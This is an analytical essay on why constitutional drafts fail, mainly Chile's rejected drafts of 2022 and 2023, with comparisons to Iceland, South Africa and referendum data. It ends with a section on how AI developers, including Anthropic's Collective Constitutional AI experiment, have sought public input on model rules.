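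More generally, let *S* be the value of the existing constitution, *D* the value of the draft and *B* the value of the better one. Rejection makes sense when the chance of getting the better one is greater than (*D* − *S*) / (*B* − *S*). In the example this is 40%. The less a draft improves on the existing constitution, the smaller the chance needs to be. Someone who thought the draft was worse than the 1980 constitution would have rejected it even without the promise.

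Many opponents of the draft wanted constitutional change. Datavoz (2022) surveyed 1,100 people before the referendum, and 28% of those intending to reject the draft said they had voted for a new constitution in 2020. An Ipsos survey reported by Semanario Local found that four in five Chileans wanted the constitution reformed whichever side won, while 13% wanted to keep it unchanged. Larrain and colleagues cite post-referendum polls in which 79% still favoured changing it.

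In the Universidad Alberto Hurtado survey, however, most of those who had voted against the draft but wanted constitutional change preferred reforming the existing constitution to writing a new one. Of all those who had voted against the draft, 60% wanted reform, 23% wanted to start a new process and 18% wanted to leave the text alone.

The university also says that 57% of opponents had voted with a better process in mind, but its question does not show this. Respondents chose the statement closer to their view of the result: that rejection opened an opportunity for a better process, or that it had wasted two years. Someone who voted against the draft out of dislike for Boric could easily agree with the first. CEP's list of reasons for rejecting the draft did not include the hope of a better one.

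Supporters of the draft also promised to reform it after it was approved. Both campaigns were therefore asking voters to trust politicians to improve a constitution later. In a poll taken between 26 July and 7 August, UNAB's *Resultados sondeo Caminos Constituyentes 2022* (2022) found that about 49% of respondents doubted Congress would fix the draft's flaws before they took effect. Rejection had the advantage of keeping a familiar constitution in force while voters waited for changes.

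## Why did Chile's second draft fail too?

Three months after voters rejected the Convention's draft, most of Chile's parties agreed to try again. They signed the Agreement for Chile on 12 December 2022, and Congress wrote its terms into the existing constitution a month later. The populist Party of the People did not sign, and neither did the Republican Party, which José Antonio Kast had founded in 2019 to the right of the traditional conservative parties.

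### The new rules

Most of the new rules answered a complaint about the Convention:

| Complaint about the Convention | Rule for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Members started from a blank page | An Expert Commission of 24, half chosen by the left and half by the right, wrote the first version |
| No court could enforce the limits on the draft's content | Congress fixed twelve principles, and a technical committee of 14 lawyers checked the text against them |
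| Independents won many seats and answered to no party | Independents could no longer form their own lists, and the country elected a Chilean Council of 50 by the method it uses for the Senate |
| Small Indigenous electorates filled 17 reserved seats | The number of Indigenous seats depended on how many people voted for Indigenous candidates |
| Most voters had stayed away from the election | Voting for the Chilean Council was compulsory |

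Congress kept gender parity but lowered the majority needed for each article from two thirds to three fifths, which later mattered a great deal.

Five of the twelve principles ruled out things that the 2022 draft had contained or its opponents had feared. The nation would be "one and indivisible", with Indigenous peoples as part of it, so Chile could not become plurinational. The state would be unitary and decentralised. Chile would have a Senate, a Chamber of Deputies and a single court system. The constitution would protect property "in its various forms", along with other basic rights. The flag, coat of arms and anthem would stay.

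The other seven were less pointed. Six covered popular sovereignty, human rights, independent bodies such as the central bank, civilian control of the armed forces and police, emergency powers, and the protection of nature. The seventh, a gain for the left, defined Chile as a social and democratic state that would expand social rights, though within its means and through private as well as public institutions.

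Neither side could fill the technical committee alone. According to El Maule Informa, its members had to be lawyers with at least 12 years' experience, and the Chamber of Deputies proposed them as a single list that needed four sevenths of the votes in both the Chamber and the Senate. But the committee could only exclude clauses that broke a principle, so it couldn't make a majority compromise on everything else.

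### A draft by consensus

The Expert Commission worked from March to June 2023. An article needed 14 of the 24 votes, and each side had 12. The commission's president, the law professor Verónica Undurraga, explains in *The Chilean Constitutional Process* that nobody was going to defect, so the two sides had to write every provision together. They also agreed that no deal was final until they had settled the last one. The Convention, by contrast, had settled its articles one at a time.

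The experts, nominated by parties ranging from the Communists to the Republicans, approved the text unanimously or nearly so. They called it "nobody's dream constitution". It kept the 1980 constitution's rules that reassure investors, strengthened social rights and added a chapter on the environment. It also let private providers offer social services alongside the state. Undurraga says the aim was to let governments of the left or right carry out their programmes, whereas the 1980 constitution had obstructed the left.

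Sebastián Soto, who had suggested the Convention's committee procedure, was the Commission's vice-president. In *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile*, he argues that the experts could compromise only because much of their negotiation was private. That is awkward for advocates of open drafting, but it also helped that the experts had equal numbers on each side and did not have to win an election.

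Most Chileans knew little about any of this. Undurraga writes that many had lost interest by the time the process began and thought politicians had "already cooked" it.

Members of the public could again propose articles, this time as changes to an existing draft and with 10,000 signatures instead of 15,000. The elected Chilean Council was free to refuse them. The clearest match between an initiative and the text was on pensions. The Council's draft guaranteed workers' ownership of their pension savings, as "Not with My Money" had asked of the Convention. But the political right had wanted this all along, so the initiative probably made little difference.

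### The right wins the Council

Voters elected the Chilean Council on 7 May 2023:

| List | Share of valid votes | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Republican Party | 34.3% | 23 |
| Unity for Chile (President Boric's left-wing coalition) | 27.7% | 16 |
| Safe Chile (the traditional right) | 20.4% | 11 |
| Everything for Chile (centre-left) | 8.7% | 0 |
| Party of the People | 5.3% | 0 |
| Indigenous candidates | 3.0% | 1 |
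| Independents | 0.5% | 0 |

An article needed the votes of three fifths of the 51 members, or 31. The two right-wing lists had 34 members between them, so they could pass articles without anyone else's support. Blocking an article took 21 members, which the Republicans had on their own. The left and the Indigenous member together had 17, too few to block anything.

This was nearly the reverse of 2021, when the right had been 15 seats short of a veto. But the Convention's majority had been split among many lists, while the Council's belonged to two lists that shared an interest in the next elections. The left of 2023 was also a larger minority, with a third of the seats compared with the right's 24% in 2021.

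Under the old two-thirds rule, the left and the Indigenous member would at first have been one vote short of a veto. Then a Republican gave up his seat before the Council opened, leaving the right with 33 of 50 members, slightly under two thirds. Read strictly, the old rule would then have required the right to win one vote from the other side. But the parties had lowered the threshold five months earlier, again without knowing which side would need the lower one.

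The right's share of seats also overstated its support. Its two lists won 55% of the valid votes and 67% of the seats, partly because the centre-left ran separately from Boric's coalition and won no seats with its 878,000 votes. Another 2.76 million people, 21% of those who voted, spoiled their ballots or left them blank.

Soto suggests that the Republicans' victory was a vote against the process, since they were one of the few parties to oppose it. If so, voters who opposed a new constitution chose a party that shared their view to finish writing one. Luis Silva, the Republican with the most votes, said his party had never wanted to replace the 1980 constitution.

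### From the experts' draft to the Council's

The Council kept only 22.6% of the experts' articles intact, according to Undurraga. She thinks the Republicans used the text as an election platform, with some clauses for voters who took little interest in politics and others for the party's conservative base. The traditional right resisted at first and then went along. These clauses caused some of the main disputes:

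- **Abortion.** The 1980 constitution already told the law to protect the life "del que está por nacer", roughly "of the one about to be born". The Council's draft changed "del que" to "de quien", which refers more clearly to a person. Opponents feared that courts would use the new wording to strike down the law that allows abortion in three circumstances.
- **Immigration.** The draft required the state to expel foreigners who had entered illegally as quickly as possible, and provided for a border police force.
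- **Taxes.** It exempted people's main home from property tax. Many cheaper homes were already exempt, so critics said the benefit would go mostly to the better off.

None of these clauses clearly broke one of the twelve principles, so the technical committee could do little about them.

The second draft gave the environment less attention than the experts' text did. In Mongabay's *Chile again rejects constitution rewrite* (2024), the environmental lawyer Ezio Costa says that those who controlled the Council would have preferred not to mention climate change at all. The environment committee rejected a proposal to protect glaciers, biodiversity and the sea.

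The Council approved the complete draft on 30 October with votes only from the right. Soto points out that the draft had fewer rights and fewer highly specific rules than the Convention's. But it reflected no more agreement between the two sides than the Convention's draft had.

### The December referendum

On 17 December 2023, 55.8% of voters rejected the draft, with turnout at 84.5%. Americas Quarterly's *REACTION* calls Chile the first country to turn down two constitutional proposals in a row. BNN Bloomberg's *Chile rejects second proposed constitution as political gridlock worsens* quotes Kast as saying, "We failed in our efforts to convince the Chilean people."

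Polls had pointed to a heavier defeat. In mid-September, before the Council had finished, a Cadem poll put opposition at 71%. By early November it had fallen to 50%, with 32% in favour and 18% undecided. Voters had therefore turned against the draft before the text was final, as they had in 2022, but this time some of them later dropped their opposition.

The vote totals suggest where the draft's support came from:

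| | Council election, May 2023 | Referendum, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing lists / for the draft | 5.54 million | 5.47 million |
| Other lists / against the draft | 4.57 million | 6.89 million |
| Spoiled or blank | 2.76 million | 0.65 million |

The draft won almost exactly as many votes as the right had won in May. The other side gained 2.3 million votes, while spoiled and blank ballots fell by 2.1 million. The simplest reading is that the right kept its voters but won over hardly anyone else, and that many people who had cast spoiled or blank ballots in May voted against the draft in December. The totals cannot prove this, because voters could have moved in both directions.

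### Why it failed

Of the explanations that concern the draft's text, the clause on unborn life has the most support. *Gambling on the Constitution*, the conjoint experiment on this draft, found the clause pivotal. By one estimate, 70% of women under 34 voted against the draft. That figure is an inference because ballots are secret, but it fits Undurraga's view that women and young people were instrumental in the result. International IDEA reports that critics believed women's rights and the country's secular character were at stake. In *From Upheaval to Uncertainty* (2026), Undurraga writes that Kast avoided his long-standing campaign against abortion and gender policies when he ran for president in 2025, saying an emergency government would have no time for it.

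Soto gives more weight to fatigue. He argues that after a decade of debate, people no longer believed a new constitution would change their lives. DW's *Why Chileans rejected new constitution proposals* (2023) likewise describes widespread disillusion in the months before the vote.

Voters were clearly tired of the subject, but this may not have helped the "no" side. Either vote would have ended the process, and approving the draft would have settled the question more firmly. Undurraga thinks voters' wish to be finished with it would have helped a consensus text pass. Fatigue also fits badly with the fall in spoiled and blank ballots from 21% in May to 5% in December, when voters had a clear question to answer.

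Soto's other explanation is that Chileans had acquired a habit of voting "no". He reads all three referendums since 2020 as rejections of the political elite. The 2020 referendum fits this explanation only loosely, because "approve" won.

The geography of the vote differed between the two referendums, which is further evidence against the idea that a general dislike of politicians decided both. Places that had favoured Boric in the 2021 presidential runoff were more opposed to the second draft, and places that had favoured Kast were less opposed. Municipalities with fewer than 10,000 people collectively approved the second draft, although rural areas had been among the most hostile to the first.

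Undurraga does not believe what she calls the most disconcerting hypothesis, that Chileans would have rejected any text. She thinks the experts' draft would have passed by a modest majority if both sides had campaigned for it. As president of the Commission, she has an interest in thinking so, and no referendum tested her claim. But it is plausible, because the right's voters alone supplied 44% for a draft the left opposed. A text that both sides endorsed would have needed only a small share of the left's voters as well, provided the right's voters still supported it.

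That last condition might not have held. The Republicans had opposed the process and might have campaigned against a compromise, even though their nominee had accepted the experts' text.

### What the second failure says about the first

The second defeat weakens explanations of the 2022 vote that blame the first draft's left-wing politics, its 388 articles, or Convention members who were inexperienced or sang in the chamber. Parties controlled the second process and experts wrote its initial text, but voters still clearly rejected the result. The Convention's faults may explain part of the difference in margin, since the first draft lost by 24 points and the second by 12.

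The explanation based on Boric's unpopularity needs the most revision. His approval was below 35% when the Council was elected, and his coalition opposed the second draft. If Chileans had simply voted against the president, they would have approved the draft. Second-order voting could still have mattered in both referendums, but its target must have been broader in 2023, such as the Republicans or politicians in general.

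The median-voter argument holds up better. In the earlier example, a draft at 9, on the far right, would lose just as the draft at 1 did. Undurraga argues that the Council's text reinforced the free-market model of the 1980 constitution, which later governments had moderated. Voters who wanted something between the two drafts had reason to reject both.

In 2022, 7.89 million people voted against the left's draft, but only 5.47 million voted for the right's a year later. At least 2.4 million of those who rejected the first draft therefore did not vote for the second. The Republicans seem to have mistaken a vote against the left's constitution for a vote in favour of their own. Politicians from the traditional right said much the same in a public letter that December and blamed the Republicans' "maximalism".

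Hope for a better draft was probably a weaker reason to vote no the second time. Soto writes that the government and all the major parties pledged not to call a third process, whereas in 2022 opponents of the first draft had promised another attempt. Voters who rejected the second draft were mostly choosing to keep the constitution they had.

In both failures, one side wrote the final text without the other, after an election that overstated its support. Two cases are too few to prove that this was the cause. Soto concludes that legal limits are not enough, and that drafters also need a habit of sharing "both the pencil and the eraser".

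### Chile's constitution since 2023

The 1980 constitution is still in force, but it is now easier to amend. Twelve days before the 2022 referendum, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.481* (2022) lowered the majority for amendments to four sevenths of each chamber, from a general rule of three fifths and from two thirds for some chapters of the constitution. In the 50-member Senate, four sevenths is 29 votes. Undurraga says Congress wanted to encourage people to reject the Convention's draft and to pursue gradual change instead.

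Congress has since amended the text piece by piece. In October 2025, for instance, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.773* (2025) changed the voting rights of foreigners. Undurraga sees a danger in the lower threshold, because a side that wins four sevenths of the seats could now rewrite the constitution on its own.

Few politicians have wanted a third process. Boric ruled one out for the rest of his term. In March 2025 the Communist leader Lautaro Carmona called for urgently reopening the debate, but Cooperativa's *Tras dichos de Carmona, Gobierno afirma que nueva Constitución "no es prioridad"* (2025) quotes the government's spokeswoman as saying the debate was "absolutely closed". On the right, the Independent Democratic Union said "never again", according to Cooperativa's *La UDI dice que "nunca más" habrá un proceso constituyente* (2025). Carolina Tohá, a centre-left presidential candidate,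 told Cooperativa that the earlier attempts had caused frustration and that Chile should look for other ways.

Kast won the presidency that December and took office in March 2026. In August he proposed a constitutional amendment on security, despite what Ojeda (2026) describes in *Reforma de seguridad* as a commitment to bury the constitutional debate for a good while. The amendment would have created a new state of emergency that the president could keep in place for up to 240 days without asking Congress first.

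Human Rights Watch urged Congress to reject the amendment as a threat to a broad range of rights. *Chile President's Constitutional Reform Project Criticized as Illiberal by Entire Political Spectrum*, from Observatorio Global, cites a Cadem poll in which 58% of respondents wanted the government to drop it. In Vatel (2026), *Enrique Navarro y reforma constitucional de seguridad*, a former president of the Constitutional Court says that the public still has serious constitutional fatigue and that most of the proposals belonged in ordinary law.

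By 1 September Kast could not get the 29 Senate votes the amendment needed, according to El Mostrador's *Kast rechaza retirar reforma constitucional y pone urgencia de 30 días* (2026). He withdrew it on 28 September. Wilson (2026), in *Kast le baja varios cambios a la agenda de seguridad*, reports that the amendment had split the governing parties and that the government reached a deal with Pedro Araya, a centre-left senator. Araya was one of the four sponsors of the four-sevenths rule. Two days after the withdrawal, the replacement text still had no assured majority, so in this case even the lower threshold required opposition votes.

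The opposition has no plan for a new constitution either. When the Communist politician Daniel Jadue revived the idea of a constituent process in October 2026, Boric's Broad Front, the Socialists and the centre-left Party for Democracy refused to join him, as BioBioChile's *Jadue desempolva proceso constituyente y queda solo* (2026) reports.

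## Do limits before and after drafting decide a draft's fate?

Iceland's draft stalled in parliament and Chile's two drafts lost referendums, so people outside the drafting body had the final say each time. Elster calls this need for outside approval a downstream constraint. All three bodies also worked under upstream constraints, which were set before they started. A draft's prospects should depend on whether the drafters follow their instructions and how well they can predict what its approvers will accept.

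### Why assemblies disobey

People who set up a constituent assembly often have interests to protect, and may instruct its members accordingly. In his 1995 essay, Elster describes how the Western occupiers feared that a strong central government in West Germany might turn authoritarian, so in the late 1940s they told its drafters to leave most powers to the states. Many French deputies arrived in 1789 with orders from their constituencies to give the king an absolute veto. Delaware's delegates to Philadelphia had asked for and received instructions to insist on equal voting power for every state. Such instructions can help negotiators, who can truthfully say that they are not free to give way.

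Assemblies often did not follow their orders. The French deputies refused the king an absolute veto. The Philadelphia delegates sent their text to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures, which stood to lose power under it. The Germans persuaded the Allies to drop a planned referendum by arguing that the campaign would give Communists an opening for propaganda. The state legislatures ratified the text instead.

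Elster warns those who convene an assembly, "Let the kingmaker beware of the king." He argues that a country calls an assembly because its existing institutions have failed, so the assembly has little reason to obey them.

Drafters have a harder time doing without approval of the finished text. The Philadelphia delegates could not neglect the states' interests, because the states would decide whether to accept the constitution. The small states got equal representation in the Senate, and the slave states and the trading states struck a bargain. But the states had also chosen the delegates, so it is hard to say how much of this came from fear of rejection.

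Some drafters don't fear losing a referendum. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* finds no sign that the coming referendum limited Charles de Gaulle's choices when he prepared France's 1958 constitution. About four fifths of voters approved it.

Thorarensen points out that the Althingi had given the Icelandic Council the task of revising the constitution. The Council instead wrote a complete new one, as the Philadelphia delegates had done. But the delegates also chose who would ratify their text, which the Council could not do because Article 79 left the decision to two successive parliaments.

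### The hourglass and the case against it

According to Landemore, Elster's ideal process is shaped like an hourglass. The public takes part widely before and after the drafting, and a small group writes the text in private.

Elster explains the trade-off behind this in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*. Deputies who debate in public have to sound impartial, which makes it harder to pursue their own interests openly. He calls this "the civilizing effect of hypocrisy". But publicity can also inflame passions. Elster does not claim to know how the two effects balance in general, and leaves that judgment to whoever designs the assembly.

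Landemore objects that even elected drafters are only metaphorically "We, The People", and that Iceland showed the drafting stage could be opened to the public. She thinks the public's comments could have become a continuing exchange, with the Council explaining how it had used them and the public responding. But Iceland was only a partial test of open drafting. By her own account, this exchange did not happen because the Council lacked the time, tools and training, and members did most of their work in closed sessions, alongside meetings that they filmed and published.

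The evidence from Chile favours Elster. The Convention's members benefited from attracting attention in live broadcasts, while the Expert Commission reached its compromises largely in private. Yet Iceland's Council worked far more openly than most drafting bodies and still adopted its text unanimously. Its members did not belong to party delegations and were writing an advisory text, so they had less to gain from performing. Publicity may be most harmful when drafters are also competing for political support.

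Chile's second attempt did not test Elster's hourglass model, although it began with a small group negotiating in private. A newly elected body rewrote that group's draft, whereas in the model the public reacts to the finished draft.

Landemore blames the failure of Iceland's draft on poor planning rather than openness. When Icelanders elected the drafters, nobody had decided whether parliament would revise the text or whether a binding referendum would follow. She also thinks the drafters hurt their cause by presenting themselves as outsiders fighting entrenched elites. Her suggestion that Iceland should have revised a few key articles instead is less convincing, because later prime ministers tried that and also failed.

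### South Africa's 34 principles

When South Africa wrote its 1996 constitution, a court enforced limits that politicians had set in advance. In 1993 the white minority government and its opponents, led by the African National Congress (ANC), were negotiating the end of apartheid. The government expected to lose the first election open to all races and wanted guarantees. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to write the constitution. The two sides agreed on an interim constitution with 34 principles that an elected assembly would have to follow. A new Constitutional Court would check the assembly's text against them.

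The principles required, among other things, a protected list of rights, independent courts, and provincial powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim constitution. On 8 May 1996 the assembly adopted its text by 421 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. On 6 September the Court refused to certify it. The judges found that it was too easy to amend, did too little to protect the independence of watchdogs such as the Auditor-General, and gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution.

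The judges added that most of the text complied and that the faults should not be hard to correct. The assembly passed an amended version in October, and the Court certified it on 4 December.

South Africa's Constitutional Court told the assembly exactly what was wrong with its draft, and the assembly could fix the problems and resubmit it. Voters who reject a constitution in a referendum don't give reasons, and researchers still disagree about which parts of Chile's first draft voters disliked. South Africa also had an advantage that would be hard to copy, because the parties that had negotiated the principles won most of the seats in the assembly. The Court was therefore largely holding them to what they had already agreed.

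Even so, principles can settle only what they cover, as Chile's experience with its twelve principles of 2023 shows. South Africa's success also had other causes. Michel (2017), in *The Process of Constitution-Making*, contrasts South Africa's inclusive drafting with Iraq's process in 2005, when the drafters had little time and the United States had considerable influence. He treats the process as one key reason that violence in Iraq worsened, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

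### The three drafts compared

| | Iceland, 2011 | Chile, 2022 | Chile, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the limits? | The Althingi, which listed topics and made the drafters' role advisory | Congress, after an agreement between party leaders | Congress, after a second agreement between parties |
| Who enforced them? | Nobody reviewed the draft against them | The Supreme Court could hear complaints about procedure, but no court could review the content | A technical committee of 14 lawyers |
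| Who had to approve the text? | The sitting Althingi and the next one, after an advisory referendum | Voters, in a binding referendum | Voters, in a binding referendum |
| Could the drafters predict what they wanted? | Hardly: the governing parties took no position, and nobody knew who would sit in the next Althingi | Poorly at first, because most voters had stayed away from the Convention election; better once polls turned in 2022 | Fairly well: voters had just rejected one draft, and polls were unfavourable |

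The draft with the strictest limits and the most predictable voters failed along with the other two, so enforceable principles and a known electorate do not guarantee success.

Three failures can show where a mechanism broke down, and they can disprove claims that a rule always works. They cannot show that any shared feature was the cause, because a successful draft might have had the same feature. They also cannot show how much a different rule would have improved a draft's chances. Three common claims about constitution-making are worth testing against these failures.

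### Does a referendum make drafters moderate?

A draft that must win a referendum needs to appeal to a majority, so drafters ought to moderate it. Whether they do should depend on how likely they think defeat is and how much they would mind it.

Suppose a drafter values the existing constitution at *S*, a moderate draft at *M* and their favourite draft at *V*. They think the moderate draft would pass with probability *q* and their favourite with probability *p*. Moderation pays when

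*q*(*M* − *S*) > *p*(*V* − *S*)

Suppose a left-wing member of the Convention values rejection (*S*) at 0, a moderate draft (*M*) at 6 and their favourite draft (*V*) at 10. If the favourite has a 90% chance of passing, it is worth 9 on average, more than the 6 from a moderate draft that was certain to pass. If the favourite has a 40% chance and the moderate draft 80%, they are worth 4 and 4.8, so the member should compromise.

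A Republican on the Chilean Council who is fairly content with the 1980 constitution might value it at 6 and a moderate draft at 5. This drafter would rather lose the referendum than win it with a compromise, so the threat of defeat gives them no reason to moderate.

The numbers are invented, but both situations resemble what happened. Most Convention members did not think the 1980 constitution could survive. The Chilean Council's majority had much clearer warning from the polls but still approved a text that only the right supported. The Convention dropped many of its most radical proposals, but the two-thirds rule explains that at least as well as the coming referendum does.

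Even drafters who want to please voters may be unable to predict the vote. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez argue that the first draft's fate depended on President Boric's popularity. If they are right, the Convention's members could not have planned for that, because voters elected them ten months before he took office.

Michel (2016), in *Ulysses' bonds*, gives another reason that referendums may fail to restrain drafters. In his formal model, politicians want to be free to use power for their own benefit, and citizens want a constitution that stops them. A compulsory referendum can make the drafters accept stricter limits. But countries often write constitutions in times of uncertainty, when a referendum works less well, partly because people may accept a poor text rather than wait for another.

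To test this, Michel used data on constitutional referendums held between 1945 and 2012 and checked whether the yes vote was higher in countries with more domestic conflict. It was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant in most of his models and depended heavily on a few unusual cases. Looking only at democracies would have left him with 18 referendums, too few for a meaningful analysis. Chile also fits his model poorly, since voters there rejected a draft less than three years after mass unrest, perhaps because they still had a working constitution to fall back on.

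### How often do voters reject constitutions?

The 96% approval rate that Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez give for new constitutions is slightly too high. They credit it to Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, whose own figure is 94%. The data, which Hudson published as *An Historical Dataset of the Constitutional Referendum* (2019), cover nearly all national votes on constitutions from 1789 to 2016:

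| | Votes | Approved | Approval rate | Average yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New constitutions | 179 | 168 | 93.9% | 84% |
| Amendments | 451 | 277 | 61.4% | 73% |

The 11 rejections were in the Netherlands (1798), Australia (1898), Estonia (1932 and 1933), France (1946), Uruguay (1980), Seychelles (1992), Albania (1994), Zimbabwe (2000), Kenya (2005) and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2009). Australia's draft won a majority overall but narrowly missed the required number of votes in one colony. Adding Chile's two rejections, but no other votes since 2016, would lower the approval rate to 92.8%.

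France is the closest parallel to Chile. In May 1946, French voters rejected a draft written by two left-wing parties and opposed by the centre and the right. It would have created a single-chamber parliament. The revised draft had two chambers, and voters approved it that October. Chile's second draft, by contrast, moved from one side's preferences to the other's.

The 94% rate is a poor guide to the chances of a draft like Chile's, because governments usually hold referendums they expect to win. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced ones requiring a referendum for amendments. In half of those cases, the people in charge avoided a referendum on the replacement. Many votes on new constitutions also took place under undemocratic governments, some of which probably manipulated the results.

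Some leaders who lost had badly misjudged the public, as Uruguay's military regime did in 1980. In five of the 11 cases, leaders had little or no choice about holding the vote. Elkins and Hudson therefore suspected that compulsory referendums would fail more often, but they found no statistically significant difference.

In 2019, Chile's leaders committed to holding a referendum on the new constitution before anyone knew who would write it or what it would contain. When polls turned against the draft, the leaders could not quietly drop the referendum, as a government without that commitment might have done.

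A high approval rate also cannot show whether referendums restrain drafters. Michel observes that drafters who expect a referendum will write something likely to pass. That would produce a high approval rate, but so would leaders avoiding risky votes or rigging them. Elkins and Hudson suggest that people asked to judge a long and complicated text tend to say yes. If so, the tendency was too weak to get Chile's 388-article draft approved.

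Counting referendums also misses drafts that fail in other ways, as Iceland's did.

### Does leaving parties out cost a draft its defenders?

The second claim is that excluding parties opens a text to the public but leaves nobody in parliament to defend it. Iceland supports the first half, since its Council adopted an unusually high share of public suggestions, which Hudson's theory explains by the absence of parties. The second half is too strong, because the draft had defenders in the Althingi, even a nominal majority, but they were unwilling to cut off a filibuster for it.

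One good reason to keep politicians out of the drafting is that a body that helps write a constitution tends to give itself an important role in it, as Elster argued in a 1995 essay. His most blatant example of self-interest is the Czech constitution of 1992. The Czech parliament created a Senate, apparently to reward Czech members of the federal assembly for voting to dissolve Czechoslovakia. It then held no Senate elections for at least three years, to deny those rivals public attention.

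The wider evidence is mixed. According to Michel's *Ulysses' bonds*, Ginsburg and colleagues found that constitution-making led by the executive tended to favour the executive, but found no similar pattern when legislatures were in charge. They compared both with specially elected assemblies. Michel notes that members of these assemblies may hope to enter the next parliament, so the comparison could hide a bias towards legislatures.

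Iceland excluded politicians from the drafting, but members of parliament still had to decide whether to adopt the draft. They had an interest in that decision because the draft set new rules for their own seats.

Involving parties may have benefits later. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) argues that legal limits on government and protection for civil liberties are most likely to improve when several political forces cooperate on a new constitution. This argument is about how democracies fare after adopting a constitution, so it does not show that cooperation helps a draft pass.

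Chile gives less support to the claim. The Convention's draft did not need parliamentary approval, and its most prominent defenders, Boric's government, probably lost it votes. Parties controlled the Chilean Council from the start, and its draft failed too. Later party-led attempts in Iceland also failed. Leaving parties out seems risky when parliament has to approve the text, but putting them in charge does not ensure that a draft succeeds.

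### Do supermajorities force compromise?

An ordinary law can last only until the next majority repeals it. A constitution usually takes a supermajority to amend, so Elster warns in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* that a narrow majority of drafters can bind later generations who disagree. Requiring a supermajority to adopt the text is one way to prevent this, but it works only if no side can reach the threshold alone:

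| Body | Votes needed | Largest side | Did it need its opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's assembly, 1996 | 327 of 490 | 312 (the ANC) | Yes |
| Chile's Convention | 104 of 155 | 118 (everyone except the right) | No |
| Chile's Expert Commission | 15 of 24 | 12 (either side) | Yes |
| Chilean Council | 31 of 51 | 34 (the two right-wing lists) | No |

Of the four bodies, the two in which no side had enough votes to approve text alone produced texts with broad support, while the two in which one side had more than enough produced one-sided texts. Four bodies are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because drafters bargain with the people whose votes they need.

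The Convention also shows that bargaining does not always moderate a draft. Members outside the right had to make deals with each other to reach 104 votes, but those deals made the draft longer without making it more acceptable to the right.

A higher threshold is only a partial solution, because those who set it do not yet know who will win the seats. The Expert Commission avoided this uncertainty because the left and the right each chose half its members. Michel warns that requiring unanimity would let any single member hold out for concessions.

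Elster discusses cross-voting, an older device for getting moderate drafters. In most of France in 1789, the clergy, the nobility and the commoners each elected their own deputies. In a few places, including the Dauphiné, all three groups voted together to choose each group's deputies. Supporters hoped this would favour people acceptable to everyone. The danger is that voters may choose a rival group's least capable candidates.

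A draft can also win a referendum without compromise. Michel's thesis describes how the Muslim Brotherhood used its clear majority in Egypt's 2012 assembly to give strong powers to the president, who was one of its members. About a third of eligible voters turned out, and about 64% of them approved the constitution. The army suspended it in July 2013.

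## How has the public been asked to write rules for AI models?

AI developers have asked for outside help with their models' rules several times since 2023, but have kept the final decision each time. Anthropic ran the most ambitious experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid outside teams that year to test ways of gathering public input, and surveyed people about its rules in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude after consulting experts, and Microsoft opened a consultation on a draft code of conduct.

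| Project | Who took part? | What could they change? | Who decided? | What obliged the developer to follow the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | The principles behind one experimental model | Researchers from both organisations | Nothing beyond the experiment |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | People recruited by ten outside teams | Nothing directly, since the teams were testing methods | OpenAI | Nothing |
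| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Parts of OpenAI's rules, through proposals based on their answers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | No stated commitment |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Outside experts and earlier Claude models | The draft, by giving feedback | Anthropic | No stated commitment |
| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | Anyone who responds | The draft, by commenting | Microsoft | No known commitment |

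### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In the 2023 experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not track race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

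They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But passing both questions required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. (Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per statement.) Unlike the Icelanders who sent proposals to their Council, participants also voted on each other's ideas.

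The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, because pilot participants had been confused without examples. Seven came from the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference to the outcome, but they may have mattered more than that. At least nine of the 21 are recognisable among the final principles, including five from Anthropic's text, although participants did vote for them and might have proposed similar ideas anyway.

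Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that no constitution could fulfil. One person, for example, wanted the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score:

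score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 95% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size agree with a statement, 77.5% of people support it, but its score is only 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60). The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, so a statement needed agreement from at least 72.3% of each group, and from just over 85% of each if both agreed at the same rate. In Chile's Convention, by contrast, a two-thirds majority could pass an article over the objections of the entire right.

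The researchers set the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement was enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They wanted texts of similar length because that made the training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. Half of all statements scored 0.70 or more, so a slightly lower cut-off would have let in many others.

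This method favoured statements that few people would dispute. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution did not settle the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low level of disagreement means public participation could transcend partisan divides. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and they acknowledge that people who share a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

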